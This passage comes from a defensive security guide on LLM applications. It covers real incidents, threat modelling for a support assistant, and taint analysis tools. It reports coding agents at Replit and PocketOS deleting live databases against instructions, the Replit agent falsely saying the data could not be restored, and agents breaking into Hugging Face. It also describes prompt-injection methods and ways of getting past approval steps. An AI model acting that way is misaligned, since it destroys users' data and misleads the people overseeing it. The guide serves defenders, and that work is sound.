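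Attackers soon exploited the flaw. Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* describes a campaign that used a published exploit to run commands on exposed servers. The attackers printed the servers' environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys, and tried to install Flodrix, malware that uses infected servers to flood other sites with traffic. In the cases Trend Micro examined, the malware deleted itself after an initial connection, perhaps because the attackers were only testing which servers could run it. Trend Micro shows that attackers compromised real servers but does not say how many victims there were. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May.

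Code review or static analysis could have caught this. A reviewer who asked which web addresses work without a login would have found it. So would a taint analysis tool, which traces whether untrusted data from a source (here, a web request) can reach a dangerous operation, called a sink (here, `exec`).

The fix added a login requirement but left the `exec` call, because Langflow lets logged-in users run code by design. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* describes CVE-2026-0770, a later flaw at the same web address that also involved `exec` and needed no login.

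### Access tokens stolen from a chatbot company

Drift is an AI chatbot, owned by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites. It uses OAuth tokens to connect to a business's other systems, mainly the customer database service Salesforce. These tokens are credentials that let one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

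Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own case. The attacker logged in on 12 August, spent several days studying its support system, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. In The Record's *Salesloft*, Larsen, an analyst at Google, put the total number of victims at 700 or more. One of them, the Canadian investment service Wealthsimple, said the intruder had reached customers' government IDs and social insurance numbers but had stolen no money.

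The attacker could use the chatbot's tokens without tricking the chatbot. A calendar program with the same tokens would have been just as useful, although the headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent".

It is harder to say which review would have kept the attacker out of Salesloft. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that the company had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or why the cloud environment held the tokens. A threat model of Drift should have listed those tokens among the most valuable things Drift stored, and the clean-up included threat modeling.

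A permissions review would have helped Drift's customers. Cloudflare used the chatbot to let website visitors get in touch, but its token gave read access to the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Salesloft said that legitimate Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. If customers had accepted the tokens only from those addresses, the stolen copies would probably have failed. Cloudflare now recommends minimum permissions and address restrictions for such connections.

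### Coding agents that deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and let the agent write and run the code, a practice known as vibe coding. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr says the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything.

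The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it himself, so the lasting harm was mainly lost time. The Stack dismissed the affair as overblown, noting that Replit had backups and a one-click restore.

SaaStr says that the agent "panicked" and "lied", and *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it admitted to panicking when questioned. These accounts are poor evidence of why it deleted the data, because a model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text that may have little to do with what caused the action. The app's design is the cause that outsiders can check. The app used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent could delete from it.

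A design review could have caught the problem by asking which database the agent could reach during development. Lemkin's instructions in capital letters were only part of the prompt and could not prevent the deletion, but denying the agent access to the live database would have. Within days, Replit began separating development and live databases automatically, and its chief executive wrote that the deletion "should never be possible".

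A similar failure happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes about 30 hours of disruption before the company recovered its data. A permissions review should have checked whether one set of credentials could delete both the data and the backups.

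Agents can also cause security incidents outside the organisation that runs them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported the break-in the following month.

### Prompt injection by real attackers

By 2026, people other than researchers were writing prompt injections. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October, another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails that carried hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a message for the human reader (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*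 (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

These findings show that attackers are trying to manipulate AI agents and assistants with hidden text, which was much less clear when Aim Security published EchoLeak, but they do not by themselves show that any agent paid or any assistant obeyed. Adding hidden text to a web page or a mass email takes almost no effort, so an attacker could profit even if nearly every agent ignored it. Zscaler and Barracuda have a commercial interest in reporting such threats because they sell protection against them, though a hidden instruction on a live website is easier to verify than a survey answer.

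Demonstrations are far more common. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and the memory that agents keep between sessions. These demonstrations show that the defences in well-known products can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed against the agents that businesses use, because researchers choose targets they expect to break and can keep trying until an attack works.

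### What the records leave out

The advisory study covers open-source packages, so it would not include an application that a company builds for itself. If hidden text on a web page made the shop's assistant refund $100, the shop would probably record a bad refund and nobody would publish an advisory. Providers of hosted services can often fix a flaw without any action by customers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, so they have less reason to announce it. Most of the organisations that confirmed an AI security incident in Cobalt's survey have presumably not published anything like Cloudflare's timeline.

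GitHub's advisories also have no field to mark whether AI was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to search by keyword. About 12% of the 295 advisories they collected concerned packages with little connection to LLMs. They could exclude these by reading the documentation, but nobody knows how many relevant advisories never mentioned a keyword. To estimate that number, researchers would have to read a random sample of the advisories that the search rejected. Even a low rate could matter, because if the search had rejected 10,000 advisories and 1% of those involved an LLM, it would have missed 100.

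The weakness labels are unreliable. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists the Langflow flaw under missing authentication but describes it in the summary as code injection. Both are accurate, but a count of weakness types could differ depending on which one the researcher used. Some entries may not describe real flaws. Sunkavally calls four earlier Langflow CVEs "questionable" because they seem to assume that the attacker already has a password or that the owner has switched off the login.

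Collections of incidents have similar problems. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents whose entries are partly AI-generated. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. Anyone adding up harm from such entries would overstate the harm in this case, and would also have to decide whether to count Drift.

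Severity scores estimate what a flaw could allow, not what happened. EchoLeak, for example, scored up to 9.3 but has no known victims. The Drift thefts had at least 700 victims, but vulnerability catalogues are not designed to record such thefts, because a stolen token is not a fault in a particular version of a package.

### Old flaws or a new discipline?

Security specialists disagree about whether AI applications mainly need established practice, applied properly, or a separate discipline. Those who favour established practice can point out that every case of confirmed harm above had a conventional remedy. A login check would have protected the Langflow servers, tighter limits on tokens would have protected Drift's customers, and separate databases and backups would have contained both deletions. The advisories list many weaknesses that programmers have known how to prevent for decades.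 Even EchoLeak depended on an incomplete link filter and an approved service that forwarded requests to anyone. On this view, an organisation that hires specialists in prompt injection before checking its logins and permissions is misspending its money.

The case for a new discipline starts with attacks that those remedies would not stop. Even if Microsoft had closed every route for data to leak through Copilot's answers, the attacker's email could still have changed the answers. It might have led Copilot to give an employee the wrong bank account for a supplier without saying where the number came from. (The EchoLeak email did tell Copilot not to mention the email.) A reviewer would find no missing login check, because Copilot was allowed to read the email and the employee had asked for the information. Reddy and Gujral argue that checking the input's format cannot reliably prevent this,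 because natural language has no fixed format.

Supporters of a new discipline can also explain why the advisories look so conventional. Shifat and colleagues' count of weakness types is the best evidence for the other side, but they argue that the CWE label describes the defect in the code and omits the path through the model that leads to it. They conclude that reviewers need both CWE and OWASP's list of LLM risks. Harm caused entirely by the model's answers, without a defect in the code, might never become an advisory.

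Established practice partly addresses this too. Hardy described the confused deputy problem well before LLMs existed, and security engineers have long limited what untrusted programs can do. Reddy and Gujral recommend minimum permissions and several layers of defence, along with newer measures such as separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether it is enough to limit the damage a manipulated model can do. It may well be enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for a careful employee to check. The evidence so far suggests that most organisations should start with conventional security checks, since their absence explains most of the documented harm. But conventional attacks are easier to record than manipulated answers, so the records can't be used to estimate how large the remaining problem is. Even if the shop caps refunds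 at $100 and restricts which web addresses its assistant may visit, it still won't know how often a well-worded email gets a refund that isn't owed.

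## Mapping the system and modelling its threats

The shop can prepare for a well-worded email without knowing how often one would succeed, by assuming that one might and working out what could follow. Infosecurity Magazine lists four central questions of threat modelling: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Even the first question takes some work to answer for the support assistant, because much of what shapes its behaviour is not in the shop's code repository.

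### What the repository does not show

A reviewer who opens the repository will find the refund function and the code that assembles the prompt. The team should begin with an inventory of the parts that may be somewhere else:

- the model and its exact version
- the prompt template, which staff may edit in a separate program
- the help pages the assistant searches, and who can change them
- any memory it keeps between conversations
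- its tools, and the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does
- the credentials behind each tool, and what they permit
- AI features in bought software, such as the reply-drafting button in the help-desk program

Tool descriptions become part of the prompt, but they are easy to overlook. When a tool runs on an outside MCP server, the server's owner writes the description and can change it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) warns that a tampered description can alter an agent's behaviour even if no program file changes, and recommends pinning the version of every description and treating descriptions as code.

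*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) provides a fuller template. It has fields for the agent's owner, what the agent may do without approval, which data it can read and store, and which logs it keeps. A field can be marked "unknown", which is useful for bought software. The shop can't read its help-desk supplier's prompt, but it can ask what the feature reads, whether it can take actions, and how to switch it off. If the supplier won't answer a question, the shop records that item as "unknown" in the inventory.

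### What an AI bill of materials covers

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components so that users can check, for example, whether they are running a library with a newly published flaw. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has extended the idea to AI with a voluntary list of 50 minimum elements. The elements describe the system and its data flows, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures, performance, and the SBOM itself.

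The shop can't fill in some elements for a hosted model. One is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's file, which would show if the model had been swapped for another. The shop has no access to the file, so it has to enter "unknown".

The G7 list has no separate element for prompts, tool descriptions, permissions or credentials. A supplier could mention them under broader headings such as security controls, but it could also fill in all 50 elements without saying that its product can issue refunds. The working group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy but left it out, noting that countries may handle the subject differently, for example through safety requirements.

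Dutta and Moharir designed their template to fill this gap. By their count, it covers 14 of 16 relevant capabilities, compared with 1.5 for existing AI bills of materials, though they chose the 16 themselves. They also made 33 changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their comparison program identified all 33. Because they made the changes in the records, the test shows only that software can compare two files. The program would not detect a tool that a developer added without updating the record. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a way to generate part of the record from source code, including which agents can call which tools. That would catch some omissions, but not changes to a description hosted on someone else's server.

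### Drawing the data flows and listing the actions

Next, the team draws a data flow diagram. The basic version shows outside parties, processes, data stores, and the flows between them (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*). The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees.

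Two boundaries matter most for the assistant. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) places one at the code that builds the prompt, where a stranger's text can be mistaken for instructions, and another at the code that carries out tool calls.

The team should mark every flow into the prompt that contains text an outsider could have written. This includes the email and the linked web page, but also the customer's name, which the customer typed when registering, and the delivery notes stored with an order. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, describes how an attacker can put a line break and a false entry into such a field, so that the model reads the entry as a separate fact about the account. For example, a customer could register with a name followed by a line break and "refund status: approved". Even a well-protected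 order database could pass this text to the model.

For the tool calls, the team lists every action the model can cause. The assistant can look up any order, fetch any URL, refund up to $100 and send a reply. The 16 ordered pairs of these actions are few enough to check by hand. One pair, an order lookup followed by a fetch, can leak a customer's address.

The team should assume that attackers know this list too. During a year of authorised attacks on deployed agents, Microsoft's testers often learned the details they needed by asking the agent.

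### STRIDE and where it falls short

For each element on the diagram, the team then asks what could go wrong. The usual aid is STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999. All six apply to the assistant:

| Threat type | Ordinary example at the shop | Example that involves the model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | An email with a forged sender | A web page that claims to speak for a supervisor |
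| Tampering: unauthorised changes | An altered order record | Text that changes what the model takes as its instructions |
| Repudiation: denying an action | A customer denies having requested a refund | The log shows a refund but not whose words led to it |
| Information disclosure | A stolen copy of the database | A customer's address inside a web request |
| Denial of service | A flood of traffic | Very long emails that run up the model bill |
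| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra rights | A customer gets into a staff account | An email makes the assistant use the shop's permissions |

Ordinary threats make up a large part of the work. In a similar exercise with a privacy checklist, described in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), three modellers found 98 threats to an assistant made up of several agents. Only nine depended on a newly added characteristic of generative AI.

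Researchers disagree about how to adapt STRIDE, which sorts threats into six categories, to software that contains AI models. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection and unintended tool calls. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the original six but reinterprets them, so that tampering includes corrupted training data and elevation of privilege means jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its restrictions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* splits tampering in two, because the code that builds the prompt is separate from the code that carries out tool calls.

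The split is probably the most useful of these for the shop, since developers can use it to decide where a check belongs. Prompt injection is a way of causing the harms in the other six categories, so a team that gives it a seventh category still has to work out what the attacker would gain, although the extra category does make prompt injection hard to skip.

These changes don't cover accidents, because STRIDE is designed to find threats from attackers. It also focuses on one element at a time, so the pairs of actions need a separate check.

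### Whether the methods find real flaws

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares two threat-modelling tools on a cloud system and a banking application, which other developers had built with a total of 70 deliberate flaws. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram, covered 39 of the flaws but missed all ten in the banking application's AI customer support. The researchers' own tool, which uses an LLM and several lists of AI threats, covered 65, including all ten in the customer support.

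The gap between 39 and 65 overstates the new tool's advantage. The researchers didn't penalise either tool for listing irrelevant threats, so a longer list would tend to score better, and the 65 includes the merged results of two configurations that had extra documentation. When the new tool had only the diagram to work from, its lead was smaller but still clear: it covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool.

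A method designed for AI can also have large gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three such methods on a small company's program that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. The one based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, although strangers' emails go straight to the model. All three missed five of the nine OWASP risks that applied to the program: excessive agency, supply chain flaws, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of its instructions, and misinformation. The study covered only one system, and the researchers themselves judged which findings matched which risks.

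Both studies compare one method with another. No study appears to compare AI applications built with a threat model to similar ones built without one, so the benefit of threat modelling itself is unmeasured. The argument for it rests on individual cases such as EchoLeak.

### What each threat list is good for

**Microsoft's guidance** is the best of the four main references for running the exercise. In its February 2026 article on AI risk, Microsoft tells teams to start with what they are protecting, including users' safety and trust, and to write down what the system must never do. The article is also the strongest on accidents, describing people who mistake a model's output for expert judgement, use the model for unintended purposes, or accept errors that the design makes hard to spot. A shorter companion, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, acknowledges the drawbacks of the resulting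 controls, including slower responses and staff time for reviews and approvals. Neither document catalogues attacks.

**OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications** is better for catching omissions. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition starts with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. It then lists supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. Embeddings are the numerical form in which many applications store text for searching.

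A team shouldn't copy this ranking into its own threat model. OWASP (2026) tested the ranking against thousands of incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts would also be low if attackers seldom tried it. Improper output handling ranks last, although it applied to ten of the 18 prompt injection advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled.

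***OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*** (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is the list to add when an agent keeps memories, uses outside tools or works with other agents. It covers risks such as poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, failures that spread from one system to the next, and people approving a harmful action because the agent explained it well. Its labels can mislead, though. For example, the list gives the Replit deletion as a case of "rogue agents", and a team that took the label at face value might worry about the model's motives and leave the development agent connected to the live database.

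**MITRE ATLAS** is a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It helps a team turn a heading such as "prompt injection" into a sequence of steps that a tester can try. One of the methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested uses it to build attack graphs. ATLAS offers little help with accidents because its entries describe what attackers do. OWASP's 2026 LLM list includes references to ATLAS, so a team can pick a risk from the list and look up the attack steps in ATLAS.

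### The support assistant's threat model

The shop's obvious assets are its money and its customers' names, addresses and orders. It also needs to protect its customers' safety and their trust in emails from its address. The team can use this list to write three rules. The assistant must never send one customer's details to anyone else, refund more than the customer paid, or direct anyone to a fake payment page.

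Outsiders can get text into the prompt through the email, the linked page, the customer-written fields in the order record, and the description of any tool that another company runs. The team also lists the help pages, because an attacker who took over a staff account could edit them. From this list, the team can trace three attacks, starting with the most serious.

**Customer data sent to a website.** An attacker emails a complaint with a link to a page that contains hidden instructions. They direct the assistant to look up a series of order numbers, then request a URL on the attacker's site that includes the names and addresses it found. The lookup function accepts any order number, so every customer whose orders the shop holds is at risk. The shop should make the function return only the orders of the customer who wrote, and it should identify that customer through a login because anyone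 can forge an email's sender.

An attacker could use the system to put a fraudulent link in a genuine email. The attacker sends a complaint that appears to come from a victim's address, worded so that the model includes a link for "confirming card details" in its reply. The shop then sends that reply to the victim from its real address. Requiring a login would stop most of these attacks. The program should also refuse to send any reply that contains a link to another site.

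An attacker can use a hidden note or a persuasive story to get the model to request a $100 refund for a $38 lamp. The refund function checks only that the amount is within the $100 limit, so it approves the request, and the attacker can try again the next day with the same order. The function should add up earlier refunds on the order and never let the total exceed the price paid.

The accident can happen without an attacker. The customer with the broken lamp asks whether it is safe to use until a replacement arrives, and the assistant replies that it is. The base is cracked, a wire is exposed, and the customer gets an electric shock. This can happen because the model produces an answer whether or not anyone at the shop has examined the lamp. The order record shows which products are electrical, so ordinary code can add a fixed warning to every reply about one of them.

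The team then records the worst outcome before and after each control, and who is responsible for it:

| Threat | Worst outcome now | Worst outcome with the control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to a website | 20,000 customers' details | The writer's own details | Order system developer |
| Fraudulent link | Card fraud against anyone whose address the attacker has | A misleading email without a link | Email system developer |
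| Undeserved refunds | $100 per request, without end | The price of each order, once | Payments developer |
| Unsafe advice | Serious injury | Bad advice next to a correct warning | Product safety manager |

The unsafe advice should rank first by worst outcome, above all three attacks. A team that used only STRIDE would not have listed it.

### Ranking a threat when nobody knows its likelihood

Risk managers traditionally multiply a threat's impact by its likelihood. For the refund attack, the shop would need the share of manipulative emails that work, which depends on wording that attackers haven't written yet. It can set a limit on the loss instead. Suppose the program allows n refunds a day of at most r dollars each, and an unknown share p of them are fraudulent. Then:

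expected daily loss = p × n × r ≤ n × r

With 20 refunds a day at up to $100 each, the loss can't exceed $2,000 a day, whatever p is. If the shop could survive losing that much every day until it noticed, it can go ahead without estimating p. Otherwise, it can lower n or r. An attacker could still use up the day's 20 refunds and leave honest customers waiting, so the shop needs staff who can approve more.

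The limit has to be one that code enforces, not an instruction in the prompt.

Microsoft's guidance similarly sets priorities by impact and chooses the kind of response by likelihood, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for some rare ones. One reason is that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. This argument is weaker for a small business. At 500 emails a day, the shop would see a one-in-a-million accident about once every five and a half years. Those odds don't apply to attacks, even on a small shop, because an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again.

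Ranking by impact alone also stops being useful if a team imagines a catastrophe for every threat. The record should describe what the tools and permissions allow. When two outcomes are about equally bad, even a rough guess at likelihood is a sensible way to rank them.

Some harms are hard to limit. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature that they cannot defend without unacceptable harm. The shop's assistant fetches web pages only to see photographs of damaged goods. If customers uploaded the photographs to the shop's own site, the team could remove the fetch tool. This would keep hidden text on web pages from reaching the assistant and close the route by which customers' addresses leave.

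### How threat models fail in practice

One common mistake is to draw the model inside the trusted part of the diagram, next to the order database, because the shop chose it and pays for it. The refund function is then designed to trust the model's requests. nccdavid argues that designers should treat a language model as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would deny an attacker. Taken literally, this would rule out the assistant, because it needs to issue refunds and no shop would let an attacker do that. A workable version gives the model the current customer's rights, plus a few listed exceptions with limits set in code.

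A team may also mistake a human approval step for a complete control. Microsoft's testers got past such steps more consistently than any other safeguard, partly by wearing reviewers down with requests and partly by splitting a harmful action into parts that each looked harmless.

Other threat models are accurate but have no effect because they list threats without assigning owners. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied the three methods, then surveyed seven members of the company's development team who had read about the results but had not used the methods themselves. They valued the findings on prompt injection, and one called it "a real eye-opener". To use the methods in their own work, they wanted templates, short training, clear ownership and a link to their existing task tracker. In the shop's case, "undeserved refunds" should become a task for the payments developer, with a deadline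 and a test that shows when the control works.

A threat model can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *The Agentic SDLC* (Anderson, 2026) argues that whiteboard sessions and spreadsheets are too slow now that AI agents write and change so much code, and that teams need to automate the process. This is the opinion of a practitioner who works in software security at the insurer GEICO, not the result of a study. A small team can at least automate the comparison of inventories, so that a new tool or a reworded description produces an alert.

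Suppose the shop later connects a delivery company's MCP server, so that the assistant can track parcels and change where they go. The delivery company's tool descriptions and tracking notes enter the prompt, and the assistant gains a fifth action, which adds nine ordered pairs to the original 16. One new pair is looking up an order and then changing its delivery address. An attacker who forged a customer's email could redirect that customer's parcel, and the shop's table doesn't cover stolen goods.

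## What code review and static analysis can find

The shop's threat model lists functions that its developers need to change, such as the order lookup and the refund. A reviewer can check those changes by reading the code. It is harder to check that the threat model covers every route from untrusted text to a harmful action. Static analysis can trace such routes automatically in conventional software, but it can't follow them through a call to an AI model.

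### How taint analysis follows data

Suppose a taint analysis tool checks this flawed version of the shop's order page:

```
number = request.form["order"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + number + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

The tool starts with a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, the dangerous operations. Form fields are listed as sources, so the tool marks `number` as tainted. The second line builds `query` from `number`, so the tool marks `query` as well. The third line passes `query` to a function listed as a sink, so the tool reports the path with its line numbers. The flaw is SQL injection, and if the developer fixes it with a parameterised query, the tool reports nothing.

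Most programs also pass data through library functions whose code the tool does not read. The tool needs a dataflow summary for each of these functions, which is a rule that states which inputs affect the output. For example, if a function converts text to capitals, its output is tainted whenever its input is. Someone has to write these rules, but they can read the function's code to do so, and each rule then holds for every call.

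### The gap at the model call

The support assistant also passes a stranger's text towards an action in three lines:

```
prompt = template.format(policy=policy, order=order, email=email)
answer = model(prompt)
run_tool(answer)
```

The gaps in the template are called placeholders. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write such a call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

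where T is the template, p₁ to pₙ are the values that the program inserts, M is the model and o is its output. A taint analysis needs to know, for each value, whether it influences o, and no code answers that question. The model might copy the customer's email word for word, reduce it to "yes", or ignore it. A small change to the template can change which of these happens.

Without a summary, a tool can treat `answer` as clean, but then it misses every attack that passes through the model. Or it can taint `answer` whenever any input is tainted, which produces warnings about inputs that had no effect.

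Xu and colleagues measured how inaccurate the fallbacks can be, using 62 Python files that each contained a model call and a dangerous operation. They listed 353 combinations of a placeholder and a sink. Three reviewers judged that in 110 of these, an attacker who controlled the placeholder could influence what reached the sink. A tool that drops the taint misses all 110, while one that reports every combination finds them all but also raises 243 false alarms.

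### One OpenClaw flaw, step by step

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. In one mode it runs only approved commands, and the user can choose to always allow a command. BusyBox is a program that contains small versions of many standard commands, including a shell, which runs whatever text it receives. OSV's *CVE-2026-22175* describes a flaw in how OpenClaw stored these approvals: it did not recognise BusyBox as a way of starting a shell. Once a user had permanently approved one command run through BusyBox, an attacker could run a different one the same way.

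Xu and colleagues trace an attack through the model:

1. The attacker sends a message with a BusyBox command that prints `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux stores scrambled passwords.
2. OpenClaw inserts the message into a prompt.
3. The model returns a tool call with that command as its argument.
4. OpenClaw compares the command with the stored approvals and accepts it.
5. A function called `spawn()` runs the command.

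A conventional taint-analysis tool can follow the first two steps and the last two. If it stops tracking the taint at the third step, it reports nothing. If it taints every model output, it reports a path from the message to `spawn()`, which can lead a reviewer to the check in the fourth step. The reviewer would still have to notice that the check doesn't cover BusyBox, because taint analysis can't determine whether a list of dangerous programs is complete.

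The public records describe only the conventional part of the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-22175* (2026) files it under CWE-184, an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, and OSV's description does not mention a model. As in the GitHub advisory study, the weakness type leaves out how an attacker's text arrives. OSV lists a high severity score of 7.1 out of 10, while OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-gwqp-86q6-w47g* (2026), rates the flaw moderate. A March 2026 assessment by the US agency CISA, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22175* (2026), recorded no exploitation.

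### PRISM, which labels what the model did

Xu and colleagues built a tool called PRISM to supply the missing summary. Because nobody can read the model's rules, they observed what models do with their inputs. They collected open-source Python programs, had an AI agent guess a plausible value for each placeholder in the programs' prompts, and ran the completed prompts to get 8,119 input-output pairs. Three models from different companies then labeled each pair from a list of 25 labels, such as "fragment copy", "translation" and "binary decision", and a label counted if at least two models chose it.

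Four of the labels mean that the input had no effect because the model ignored it, lacked the information to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused. PRISM treats an input as blocked only if all its labels are among these four. For every other input, a second step uses a model to read the program's code and decide whether the output can reach the sink.

The results use a score called F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the tool reports. The formula is:

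F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Reporting all 353 combinations as flows gives a recall of 100% but a precision of only 31.2%, because 110 are real, and an F1 of 47.5%. PRISM's best version had a precision of 72.5%, a recall of 93.6% and an F1 of 81.7%. Those rates correspond to 103 real flows found, seven missed and 39 false alarms. Xu and colleagues also mention 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, which is inconsistent with those rates. When they asked a model to judge each combination in a single step, the best F1 was 62.8%.

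F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a reviewer, because missing a flaw that gives an attacker a shell is usually worse than spending an hour on false alarms.

The comparison with 47.5% also makes PRISM look better than it is. That baseline reports a combination even if the program never passes the model's output to the sink. An ordinary taint tool that marked every model output as tainted would still follow the code after the call, and would drop many of those reports. Blocked inputs made up only 7% of the 8,119 pairs, too few to explain the improvement. PRISM's second step, which examines ordinary code, therefore probably removed most of the 204 false alarms that PRISM avoided.

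Xu and colleagues' other experiment also suggests that models use most of their input. The researchers used the labels to shorten the list of code lines that influence each prompt, so that a reviewer would have less to read. Across 295 files, the list shrank by an average of 1.1%, because 263 of the files had no blocked input to remove.

The labels may be more useful for deciding what to read first. Inputs that shaped shell commands the model wrote reached a sink in 7 of 8 cases, compared with 52 of 61 for program code and none of 11 for general summaries. A team can apply this without PRISM by first reviewing the model calls that produce commands or code.

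PRISM's main weakness is that each label describes one output for one guessed value, while an attacker chooses the value. A model may ignore a delivery note that says "leave with neighbour" but obey one that contains an instruction to the model. In the test, four of the 30 combinations labelled "ignored" did reach a sink. Xu and colleagues claim only that PRISM's summary is safe if the labels are right.

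PRISM was also tested on six OpenClaw flaws, before and after the developers fixed them, and it classified all 12 versions correctly. According to the paper, the patch for CVE-2026-22175 caused the model to refuse the attacker's request. This is puzzling, because the public records place the flaw in the approval check, which runs after the model has answered. A repaired check should stop the command whatever the model outputs. Twelve cases are too few to show that PRISM would be as accurate on other agents.

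### Sightline, which measures what the model read

Labelling is slow. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that one model needs about 10,000 tokens and 13 seconds to judge one input. The paper's tool, also called Sightline, runs a recorded prompt and its output once through an open model and measures the attention from the output to each placeholder. This takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call.

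Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. As it produces each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The reading of a placeholder is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

m(S) = Σ aᵢ, for all tokens i in S

Here S is the set of tokens in the placeholder and aᵢ is the weight on token i. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the study, has 1,152 heads.

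In a standard model, a small change to a placeholder can provably affect the output only through attention. But the amount of attention a placeholder receives doesn't reliably show whether the model used it. A model can attend heavily to a passage without using it, and in constructed examples a placeholder with almost no attention weight decides the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled calls which attention patterns go with real use, and gives each placeholder a score.

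Sightline then needs a threshold below which it can discard placeholders. Suppose the researchers have labelled calls from 1,000 families of programs, where a family is a repository and its copies. They draw one real flow from each family and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new program resembles the labelled ones, a real flow drawn from it has at most a 10 in 1,001 chance of scoring below the threshold, so Sightline misses about 1% of real flows.

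At this setting, Sightline discarded 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows, depending on which of four models had produced the output, compared with 22.4% to 37.7% for the best competing method for each model. The test covered 2,103 families of programs that Sightline had not trained on. With a threshold set using calls from a different collection, Sightline still discarded 43.8% to 60.1%.

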